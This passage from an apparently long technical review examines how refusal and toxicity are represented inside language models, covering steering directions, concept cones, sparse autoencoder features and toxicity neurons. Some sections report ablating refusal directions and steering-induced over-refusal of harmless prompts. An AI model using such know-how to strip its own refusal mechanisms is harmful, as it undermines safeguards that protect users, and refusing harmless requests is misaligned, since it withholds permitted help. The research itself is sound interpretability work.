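Joad and colleagues tested steering on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. With strong steering, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of each group. The hate-speech direction made Gemma and Llama refuse every prompt, and Qwen refuse 97% of the harmful prompts and all the harmless ones. The clearest exception was Qwen's direction for incomplete requests, which left both refusal rates at about 50%.

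Strong steering is a poor test of whether directions differ, because any two directions look the same once both make the model refuse everything. At a steering multiple of 30, the hate-speech direction made Gemma refuse 98% of harmful and 65% of harmless prompts, while the direction from prompts that treat the model as a person made it refuse 95% and 38%. At a multiple of 60, this second direction raised those rates to 100% and 66%, almost the same as hate speech at 30. The two directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.42, but they seem to produce the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal (the refusal of harmless requests) at different strengths.

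The figures for moderate steering are best used only to compare directions. At a multiple of 10, over-refusal was between 20% and 29%, below the test's supposed starting rate of 50%. Weak steering would have to roughly halve over-refusal before stronger steering increased it, which doesn't match the steady rise that Joad and colleagues describe.

A shared component would explain why such different directions have similar effects. If only this component affects refusal, the effect of adding a direction of length 1 is proportional to its cosine with the shared component. In the shared-component model, that cosine is √*c*, where *c* is the cosine between the directions for any two categories. With Gemma's average *c* of 0.55, √*c* is 0.74, so each direction would need about 1.35 times the strength to have the same effect as the shared component.

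The same could happen with toxicity. The five probes in GPT-2 had an average cosine of 0.36, so √*c* is 0.6. Subtracting the threat probe might therefore also reduce insults substantially, which would contradict the claim of selective control.

A direction can be sufficient to produce a behaviour without being necessary for it. Adding the hate-speech direction made Gemma refuse everything, but removing it changed only 0.4% of the model's refusals across all the categories.

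The directions differ more in how the model refuses. Asked how to steal money from an old lady, Gemma usually replies that stealing is wrong. With the direction from prompts that treat the model as a person, it replies that it is an AI and isn't capable of stealing. With the direction for incomplete requests, it replies that it doesn't understand. These differences were weaker in Llama and Qwen. The type of refusal also doesn't distinguish the hate speech direction from the crime direction, since both mostly produce refusals on safety or ethical grounds in all three models.

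To check that refusal style doesn't just follow the topic, Joad and colleagues had a language model rewrite the prompts behind a direction, keeping their subject but inviting a different kind of refusal. When safety-related prompts were rewritten as requests beyond a model's abilities, steering with the new direction made Gemma cite its limited abilities in 26 of 50 refusals, compared with 6 without steering. Two of the other five rewritings had no such effect, perhaps because an obviously harmful request draws a safety refusal however it is phrased.

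*Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) reports that reasoning disrupts simple steering of refusal, so these results may not carry over to models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

### One dominant direction and several smaller ones

Instead of comparing categories of prompts, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, examined what safety training changes inside a model. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests in disguise, such as those that ask the model to imagine a fictional study. They then fitted a linear map from each activation before training to the corresponding activation afterwards:

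*h*(after) ≈ *W* *h*(before) + *b*

If training changed nothing, *W* would be the identity matrix *I* and *b* would be zero. Singular value decomposition of *W* − *I* gives orthogonal directions, ordered by how much *W* differs from *I* along each one.

One direction dominates the change. After supervised fine-tuning, the change has an effective rank of 1 in the first ten layers, and the rank peaks around layer 20. In later layers, the dominant direction accurately predicts whether the model will refuse. The smaller directions respond to how a request is disguised. At layer 14, for example, the second direction responds most to words like "imagine" and "hypothetical", and the fifth to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play prompts.

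The decomposition makes these directions exactly orthogonal, as it does in ProFS, so their effects on one another are more informative than the angles between them. Pan and colleagues traced how much each direction at layer 14 contributes to the dominant refusal direction at layer 25. The dominant direction at layer 14 has a score of 0.517. The second direction, for hypothetical language, has a score of −0.108 and weakens the later refusal direction, while the fifth, for ChatGPT, has a score of 0.094 and strengthens it.

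This method probably can't reveal separate directions for insults and threats, because it finds only what safety training changed. Pan and colleagues point out that a model may already have learned to recognise toxic content in pre-training, in which case the method would miss that ability.

### Cones of directions with the same effect

The smaller directions of Pan and colleagues have different roles from the dominant one. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for several directions that all have the same role. They used gradient descent to search for orthogonal directions *b*₁ to *b*ₙ such that every combination

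λ₁*b*₁ + λ₂*b*₂ + … + λₙ*b*ₙ, with no λᵢ below 0 and at least one above 0,

controls refusal. They call this region a concept cone. With two directions, it is the quarter of a plane that lies between two arrows at right angles. The weights can't be negative, because a negative weight would reverse the effect of a direction.

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, and sampled 256 directions from each cone. The weakest directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, especially in smaller models.

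Every direction in a five-dimensional refusal cone is supposed to have the same effect, so the cone isn't evidence of five kinds of refusal. If toxicity had such a cone, the cone's dimensions wouldn't necessarily correspond to separate types such as insult and threat.

A cone can arise even when only one direction matters. Suppose refusal depends on a single direction *g*, and the *n* basis directions of a cone all lean equally towards it. Each basis direction then has a cosine of 1/√*n* with *g*, and every other direction in the cone has a higher cosine. With five dimensions, the minimum is 0.45, so adding any direction in the cone would make refusals more likely. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because Wollschläger and colleagues also tested removing directions. Removing one of the five basis directions would leave four-fifths of the squared length of *g*, so it should have a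 much weaker effect than they found for the best directions.

### Why a right angle does not establish independence

Wollschläger and colleagues also asked whether orthogonal directions work independently. In Gemma 2 2B, they trained a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction. Removing either direction reduced the cosine between the model's activations and the other direction in later layers.

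A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose each activation has one number for insult, one for threat and one for everything else. The insult direction (1, 0, 0) and the threat direction (0, 1, 0) are then at right angles. The next layer contains a single unit that responds to strong abuse of any kind, and adds

max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 3)

to both the insult number *x*₁ and the threat number *x*₂. For a comment at (2, 2, 10), the unit adds 1 to each, so the comment moves to (3, 3, 10). If we remove the threat direction first, the comment starts at (2, 0, 10) and the unit adds nothing. Removing the threat direction didn't change the insult number before this layer, but afterwards the number is 2 instead of 3. The cosine between the activation and the insult direction is 0.20 instead of 0.28.

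For a milder comment at (1, 1, 10), the unit adds nothing with or without the threat direction, so removing that direction leaves the insult number at 1. Two directions can therefore be independent for some comments and not for others. In a model with such a unit, subtracting the threat direction from a strongly abusive comment could also make the model write fewer insults.

Wollschläger and colleagues propose a stricter criterion, which they call representational independence. Two directions *u* and *v* meet it if, at every layer considered,

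cos(*x*, *u*) = cos(*x* without *v*, *u*)

cos(*x*, *v*) = cos(*x* without *u*, *v*)

Here *x* is the model's normal activation, and "*x* without *v*" is the activation at the same layer when *v* is removed from that layer and all earlier ones. Comparing the two at later layers captures indirect effects like the one in the example.

They penalized departures from these equations in their search, and found several directions that nearly satisfied the equations and still affected refusal. Each additional direction had a weaker effect. They conclude that several independent mechanisms control refusal.

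The evidence is stronger than orthogonality alone would be, but as with Cho and colleagues' similarity penalty, a search can find directions with the required geometry even if the model rarely uses them. Wollschläger and colleagues partly address this by showing that input text can change how strongly the activations express one of the directions, although they had to optimise the text to do so. They also trained all the directions to produce the same target outputs, which they acknowledge may have prevented the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

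### The failed search for a toxicity cone

In *From Directions to Cones*, this kind of search worked better for factual truth than for toxicity. Models answered yes or no to simple statements such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris." In Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, directions from cones of up to five dimensions switched at least 97% of the answers on average. In Gemma 2 2B, the rate fell from 100% with one dimension to 27% with five.

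The experimenters also compared the cones with the difference in means for truth. In Gemma 2 9B, only the first basis direction of each cone had a noticeable cosine with it. The cosines of the others were around 10⁻⁹. The experimenters interpret this as additional structure that the difference in means misses, but the procedure itself almost certainly enforced the right angles, because random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions would have much larger cosines, of about 0.017.

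The attempt with ToxiGen failed because the experimenters could not find even one working direction. They also failed to find a meaningful cone for sentiment, using 10,662 sentences from film reviews, so the problem isn't specific to toxicity. Switching a one-word answer is much easier than changing the character of a whole text.

With ToxiGen, removing the difference in means between toxic and harmless text affected only outright refusals. A direction computed this way therefore does not necessarily control whether a model writes toxic text.

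### How a toxicity direction can track refusal

Chat models refuse many toxic prompts, so the difference in mean activation between toxic and harmless prompts can include refusal. Suppose every toxic prompt adds a component *t* to the activation, and every prompt that the model is about to refuse adds a component *r*, at right angles to *t*. If the model refuses 90% of toxic prompts and 5% of harmless ones, the difference in means is

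*v* = *t* + (0.90 − 0.05)*r* = *t* + 0.85*r*

If *r* is twice as long as *t*, then *v* has a cosine of 0.86 with *r* and 0.51 with *t*. An experimenter might call *v* a toxicity direction because it separates toxic from harmless prompts, but it would mostly represent refusal.

Refusal can also hide differences between types. Suppose insults and threats have toxicity components at right angles, and the model refuses both equally often. With the same numbers, their directions would have a cosine of 0.74, entirely because of refusal.

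*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* provides evidence that chat models represent the two separately. A few fixed formatting tokens follow the user's instruction in a chat model's input. Activations mainly cluster by whether the instruction is harmful at the last token of the instruction, and by whether the model will refuse at the last formatting token.

The model's mistakes are the most informative cases. Llama 3, for example, refused to answer the harmless trading question "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?" At the end of the instruction, the activations for wrongly refused questions resemble those for other harmless instructions, but at the end of the formatting tokens they resemble those for harmful instructions that the model refuses.

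The experimenters calculated a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. The cosine between them was around 0.1 in Llama 2. This is weak evidence by itself, because Llorente-Saguer found that even two directions for harm can be far apart if they come from different tokens. Steering gives stronger evidence. At the best layer for each direction, adding the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse 94% of harmless instructions, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse all of them. These refusal rates are similar, but the directions had different effects when the experimenters asked whether a harmless instruction could cause harm. The harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from no to yes, while the refusal direction mostly left it at no.

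The choice of token also affects how distinct the categories look. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence has an average cosine of 0.6 with those for other categories, while the average for the refusal directions, measured at the last formatting token, is 0.89. Someone who measured only at that token might conclude that Qwen2 barely distinguishes hate from other harms, when the similarity comes largely from refusal. Joad and colleagues also measured just before the reply, so the cosine of 0.92 between hate speech and crime in Gemma may have the same cause.

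This problem doesn't affect the five probes in GPT-2, which wasn't trained to refuse requests. In a chat model, experimenters could avoid it by comparing refused toxic prompts with refused harmless ones, and answered toxic prompts with answered harmless ones. Refusal would then be the same on both sides of each comparison, so it couldn't explain any remaining difference between insults and threats.

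## Toxicity in sparse features and single neurons

In most experiments on types of toxicity, researchers choose the categories first and then look for a direction to match each one. This makes it hard to tell whether the split between insults and threats exists in the model or comes only from Jigsaw's labels. Sparse autoencoders instead break activations down into features without any labels, and researchers work out afterwards what each feature represents.

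### How a sparse autoencoder chooses its features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called the dictionary:

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ + *b*

Here *x* is the activation, *d*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, *b* is a constant vector, and *f*ᵢ measures how active the feature is. The value of *f*ᵢ is never negative and is 0 for most features. In one example from GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 numbers, the dictionary has 1,536 features, of which about 40 are active at a time. In the simplest version, training minimises the squared error of this sum plus a penalty proportional to the total activation *f*₁ + … + *f*ₙ. A transcoder similarly uses a few active features to predict what a layer's feed-forward part adds to the residual stream. Researchers can then trace how features in early layers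 affect those in later layers.

In the sheet-of-paper example, insults lie at (3, 1) and threats at (1, 3), measured from the neutral comments. If the dictionary contains these two arrows, scaled to length 1, an insult needs one active feature with an activation of √10, or about 3.2. If it contains the diagonal and the contrast between insults and threats instead, an insult needs two active features with a total activation of about 4.2. The penalty is lower with the insult and threat arrows, so training moves the dictionary toward them, even though their cosine is 0.6. Singular value decomposition of the same two arrows gave the diagonal and the contrast.

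### Two early features predict a toxicity probe

If a model divides toxic language into insults and threats, a toxicity probe's score should depend on separate features for each. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced which transcoder features produce such a score in Gemma 2 2B. Their probe was the difference between the model's mean activations on 5,000 toxic and 5,000 harmless sentences. At layer 22, where the score rises most steeply, the probe classified 90% of held-out sentences correctly.

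For each of 100 prompts, the researchers recorded which of the most active features were present and predicted the probe's score from this alone. The rank correlation between predicted and actual scores, which is 1 if both put the prompts in the same order, was above 0.66 at every layer and peaked at 0.86 at layer 10.

Two features from the first layer contributed most to the predicted score. One is active on words that disparage someone's intelligence or sanity, the other on strong expletives and slurs. Each was present in about half the prompts and shifted the predicted score by more than 17 points, enough to change its sign. A feature at layer 5 also helped with prompts in which the harm depends on context.

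These results support the view that toxicity has several parts, but the parts don't match Jigsaw's types. One feature covers words about intelligence, which are only one kind of insult, and the other combines obscenity with identity hate. A division by vocabulary is also unsurprising in the first layer. Neither feature would obviously be active on the threat about the parked car. If the two features are usually active on the same prompts, they may just be two cues for a single distinction between toxic and harmless text.

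The choice of data also favours vocabulary. The sentences came from ParaDetox, which pairs each toxic sentence with a polite rewording. The rewording mainly removes the rude words, so those words are what distinguish the two sentences. Palit and colleagues argue that the probe must detect the intent to harm because both sentences have the same topic, but it could be detecting the rude words instead. Threats like the one about the parked car are hard to reword politely without changing their meaning, so the data presumably contains few of them.

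The description of the expletive feature is doubtful. The feature was present in 87 of 100 film-review prompts and about equally active on positive and negative reviews. Film reviews rarely contain strong expletives, so the feature must also respond to something else. Palit and colleagues suggest that in this context it represents the evaluative style of reviews.

They also tested whether the features behind the probe's score affect what the model writes. For each prompt, they found the features that contribute to the toxicity score and those that contribute to the most likely next token, then removed the features in only one of these groups.

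| Features removed from Gemma 2 2B | Approximate number | Toxicity score | Prompts whose next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 102.5 | 0% |
| Only behind the toxicity score | 190 | 41.3 | 0% |
| Only behind the next token | 347 | 101.8 | 100% |
| Behind both | 166 | 36.5 | 38% |

Removing the features that affected only the toxicity score cut the score by 60% and never changed the next token. A feature that makes insults easy to detect may therefore have little influence on whether the model writes them. However, an unchanged next token is weak evidence that a longer continuation would stay the same. The 166 shared features affected both the score and the text, so selective control could depend on them.

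### A handful of features detects most toxic text

Features from later layers are less tied to particular words. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of sparse autoencoders for Qwen models, includes a toxicity classifier for Qwen3 1.7B and 8B that requires almost no training. For each feature, the method computes

Δ = (share of toxic texts in which the feature is active) − (share of harmless texts in which it is active)

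The classifier uses the features with the highest Δ and labels a new text toxic if any of them is active on any token. It reached an F1 score above 0.90 on English text in both models, using at most ten features from one layer. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic texts that are flagged. Since half the test texts were toxic, flagging every text would give an F1 of 0.67.

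Middle or later layers worked best, and using more than a very small number of features helped little. If each type of toxicity had only its own feature, the classifier should need several features to cover the common types. A general toxicity feature, or a dataset in which one type dominates, would explain the result better.

The method would probably miss a feature for threats even if one existed. If 3% of the toxic texts are threats, a perfect threat feature has a Δ of only 0.03, and features for common swearwords would easily outrank it. Leaving the threat feature out would also barely lower the F1 score.

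The features that *Qwen-Scope* found with English text also detected toxicity well in Russian and French, but less well in Arabic and Chinese and worst in Amharic. When *Qwen-Scope* searched each of 13 languages separately, the toxic features overlapped most in the middle layers and between related languages. These features must partly represent something more abstract than vocabulary, though related languages also share some word fragments.

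### Steering with sparse features

Adjusting sparse features can also reduce the toxicity of a model's output, but the experiments measured only toxicity in general. In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) steered GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They ran a list of profane, vulgar and derogatory terms through each model, noted which features were active, and discarded irrelevant ones by hand, leaving three to eight features per layer. On the 1,199 challenge prompts, they either set these features to zero or subtracted a multiple of one feature's direction at every token.

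Setting the features to zero reduced the Detoxify score by about 0.14 in GPT-2 and by 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma. Subtracting a single feature's direction had a much larger effect. In GPT-2, subtracting one feature at layer 5 brought toxicity close to zero but made almost all the output incoherent. In Gemma, toxicity fell to 0.11 at the strongest setting, and the text stayed about as fluent.

One sparse feature can suppress much of the toxicity that Detoxify measures, as can the single directions found with probes. The search started from a list of rude words, so it probably missed threats without such words, as GloSS probably did. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed toxicity that depends on context. Detoxify gives separate scores for insults, threats, obscenity and identity attacks, so they could rescore the same continuations to test for selective control.

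Two more recent steering methods also evaluate their output with a single toxicity score. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) selects the ten features whose average activation differs most between 300 highly toxic and 300 mostly harmless prompts, and *CircuitSteer* (2026) combines features from several layers. No study appears to have matched sparse features to Jigsaw's labels for insults and threats.

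Such a study could start with comments that have exactly one specific label and look for features that are active on threats but not on insults. It would have to confirm these features on new comments, because a large dictionary produces many accidental matches. If each irrelevant feature had a 0.1% chance of passing the threshold, about 16 out of 16,384 would pass. The researchers could then test whether adjusting each confirmed feature changes the model's threats without changing its insults.

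### A larger dictionary finds more types

Even a successful match wouldn't show how many types of toxicity a model distinguishes, because the number of features depends on the size of the dictionary. On the sheet of paper, a dictionary with room for one feature would contain the diagonal, the best single approximation to both insults and threats, and an experimenter would call it a toxicity feature. A dictionary with room for two would contain separate insult and threat features, even though the activations are the same. In larger dictionaries, the insult feature might split into insults to intelligence and insults to appearance, and eventually into features for individual words.

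This is called feature splitting, and it also happens in real dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from earlier work. A small dictionary has one feature for text in base64, a way of encoding data as characters, while a larger dictionary has three, for letters, digits and encoded plain text.

Goyal and colleagues measured how feature splitting affects steering. Steering Gemma with the best single feature from a dictionary of about 65,000 left toxicity 0.062 higher on average than steering with the best one from a dictionary of about 16,000. When they instead subtracted the sum of all the toxic features in the larger dictionary, the gap shrank to 0.01. They conclude that the larger dictionary split toxicity into narrower features, and that combining them restored most of the effect.

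That is plausible, and it would fit a component that all the pieces share. But part of the improvement may come from stronger steering, because the sum is a longer vector. Four equally long directions at right angles add up to a vector twice as long as each of them.

Feature absorption is a related problem, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs that the general feature should cover. Suppose a dictionary has a general feature for insults and a specific one for the word "moron". Both could activate on a comment with that word, but the sparsity penalty is lower if only the "moron" feature activates and its direction includes the general insult component. The general feature then stays at zero on "moron", even though it activates on "idiot" and "fool".

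If someone removed the general insult feature, the model would still write "moron", and they might wrongly conclude that the model treats this word as a separate type of abuse. The same process could hide a general toxicity feature. If the direction for each type already contains the shared component, the dictionary has no feature for toxicity in general, even if the model uses that component to process all abusive text.

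### Are sparse features the model's own units?

Leask and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders don't find a model's canonical units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that can't be divided further. Some researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would reveal such a list. If it did, one could check whether the list includes a feature for threats.

One test for completeness added features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones for GPT-2 Small. An added feature improves the reconstruction if it carries new information, but worsens it if it repeats information the smaller dictionary already has, because the reconstruction then includes that information twice. In a dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768, and the smaller dictionary did worse on texts where those features were active. A missing threat feature in a small dictionary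 is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent threats.

To test whether features can be divided, researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions learned by a first one. It rewrote each direction as a sum of about four simpler directions. The components of an Albert Einstein feature, for example, included science, famous people, Germany and words that begin with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's components, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A threat feature might similarly decompose into violence, the word "you" and the future tense, none of which is toxic by itself.

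The decomposition explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions. It also doesn't show that the components are the true units, since another autoencoder might divide them again. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size that suits the task, and are unsure whether canonical units exist.

The features can also change when researchers retrain the same autoencoder from different random weights. For standard autoencoders, the overlap between two runs can be as low as 30%. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this is a problem of design rather than a basic limit. They used TopK autoencoders, which keep only the *k* most active features for each activation. When they paired the features from two runs as closely as possible, the average cosine similarity within pairs was about 0.80 on language model activations.

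They also give a mathematical reason. Suppose every activation is a sum of at most *k* features, and different combinations always produce different activations. With enough varied data, any TopK autoencoder that reconstructs the activations perfectly must learn the same dictionary, apart from the order and scale of the features. In artificial data with 16 true features in 8 dimensions, the features learned by a TopK autoencoder had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to the true ones, compared with 0.63 for a standard autoencoder.

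This reply answers the objection about repeated runs but not the one about dictionary size. The dictionary had exactly as many features as the artificial data, but nobody knows the right number for a language model. Two runs with 16,000 features could agree perfectly with each other, and two runs with 65,000 could agree on a finer division. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes agreement between runs as a minimum requirement, since a method that gives different answers each time can't be recovering the true features. A threat feature that appeared in every run and at several dictionary sizes would be much better evidence than one from a single dictionary.

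### When a feature cannot be split into directions

Counting features also assumes that each one is a single direction. In 2024, Joshua Engels and co-authors argued that some features are irreducible and need two or more dimensions. Roughly, a feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift of the axes splits it into two parts that vary independently, or into two parts where one often stays constant while the other varies.

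Their best-known example is the days of the week, which lie on a circle in GPT-2's activations. If Monday is at (1, 0), then Tuesday is at about (0.62, 0.78) and Wednesday at about (−0.22, 0.97). The two numbers depend on each other, because if a day's first number is 1, its second must be 0. Rotating the axes doesn't remove this dependence, since the points still lie on a circle. The circle is one feature with two dimensions, but a sparse autoencoder may represent it with several features, each for a different part of the week.

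Insults and threats are probably reducible by this definition. Most insults contain no threat, so if each type has its own direction, many comments vary along the insult direction while their threat component stays at zero. But suppose hostile comments lay along a curve, from contempt at (1, 0) through menacing insults at (0.7, 0.7) to pure threats at (0, 1), with few elsewhere. The directions for contempt and threats would be at right angles and span two dimensions, yet the model would represent a single property that changes gradually. Probes for the two ends couldn't reveal the curve, so researchers would have to look at how individual comments are distributed between them.

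### Which neurons and layers respond to toxicity

Before sparse autoencoders became common, researchers often looked for concepts in single neurons. A feed-forward neuron's output is the weight *m*ᵢ on one value vector, so each toxic value vector in GPT-2 belongs to a neuron. In 2024, Xavier Suau and co-authors measured how well each neuron's output alone distinguishes toxic from harmless text. They called the best neurons experts and reduced their outputs while the model generated text. Like a general toxicity probe, this method uses only a toxic/harmless label.

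Researchers have to repeat the search in other models, because toxicity doesn't have a fixed location. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (Beniwal and Singh, 2026) compares five models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, using two methods. The first measures how much a layer's average output differs between toxic and neutral prompts. The second measures how much more strongly the model's prediction error depends on a layer for toxic prompts than for neutral ones.

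| Model | Method | Layers most associated with toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Difference in average output | Feed-forward 1 to 5 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | Gradients | Feed-forward 0 to 3 and 5, attention 1 to 4 and 6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Gradients | Feed-forward 19 to 23, attention 19 to 23 |

The contrast between TinyLlama and Llama 3.2 is the most convincing because both results come from the same method. The result for Qwen2.5 is harder to compare because its score adds up absolute differences without adjusting for the size of a layer's outputs. A layer with large outputs can therefore score highly even if toxicity changes them by only a small percentage.

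Beniwal and Singh also report that a small group of neurons dominates the high-scoring layers. They define toxic neurons as the 10% with the largest differences and calculate what share of the total difference these account for. For comparison, the top 10% would account for about 26% of the total even if the differences were random draws from a normal distribution centred on zero.

Changing the feed-forward weights in the selected layers reduced the share of unsafe responses by 6.4 percentage points in TinyLlama and 5.6 in Llama 3.2, according to one safety classifier. Changing only the attention weights raised it by 4.6 and 3.6 points. Beniwal and Singh suggest that the attention edits may cause refusals that the classifier mislabels as unsafe. A layer that differs clearly between toxic and neutral prompts is therefore not always a good place to intervene.

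The location also depends on what researchers look for. *Tripwire* (2026) searched for neurons involved in detecting harm and triggering refusals. These were most common in layers 12 to 16 of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 and layers 15 to 21 of Qwen2.5 7B, with almost none in the early layers. Beniwal and Singh found toxicity in the early layers of a smaller Qwen2.5 model. Model size could explain the difference, but it would also make sense if rude words are easy to recognise early while deciding to refuse takes more processing.

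None of these neuron studies compares insults with threats. An obvious next step would be to count the expert neurons that the two types share, but a large overlap wouldn't rule out separate directions. For example, with two neurons, insults could have the direction (1, 1) and threats (1, −1). Both types would involve both neurons, but their directions would be at right angles.
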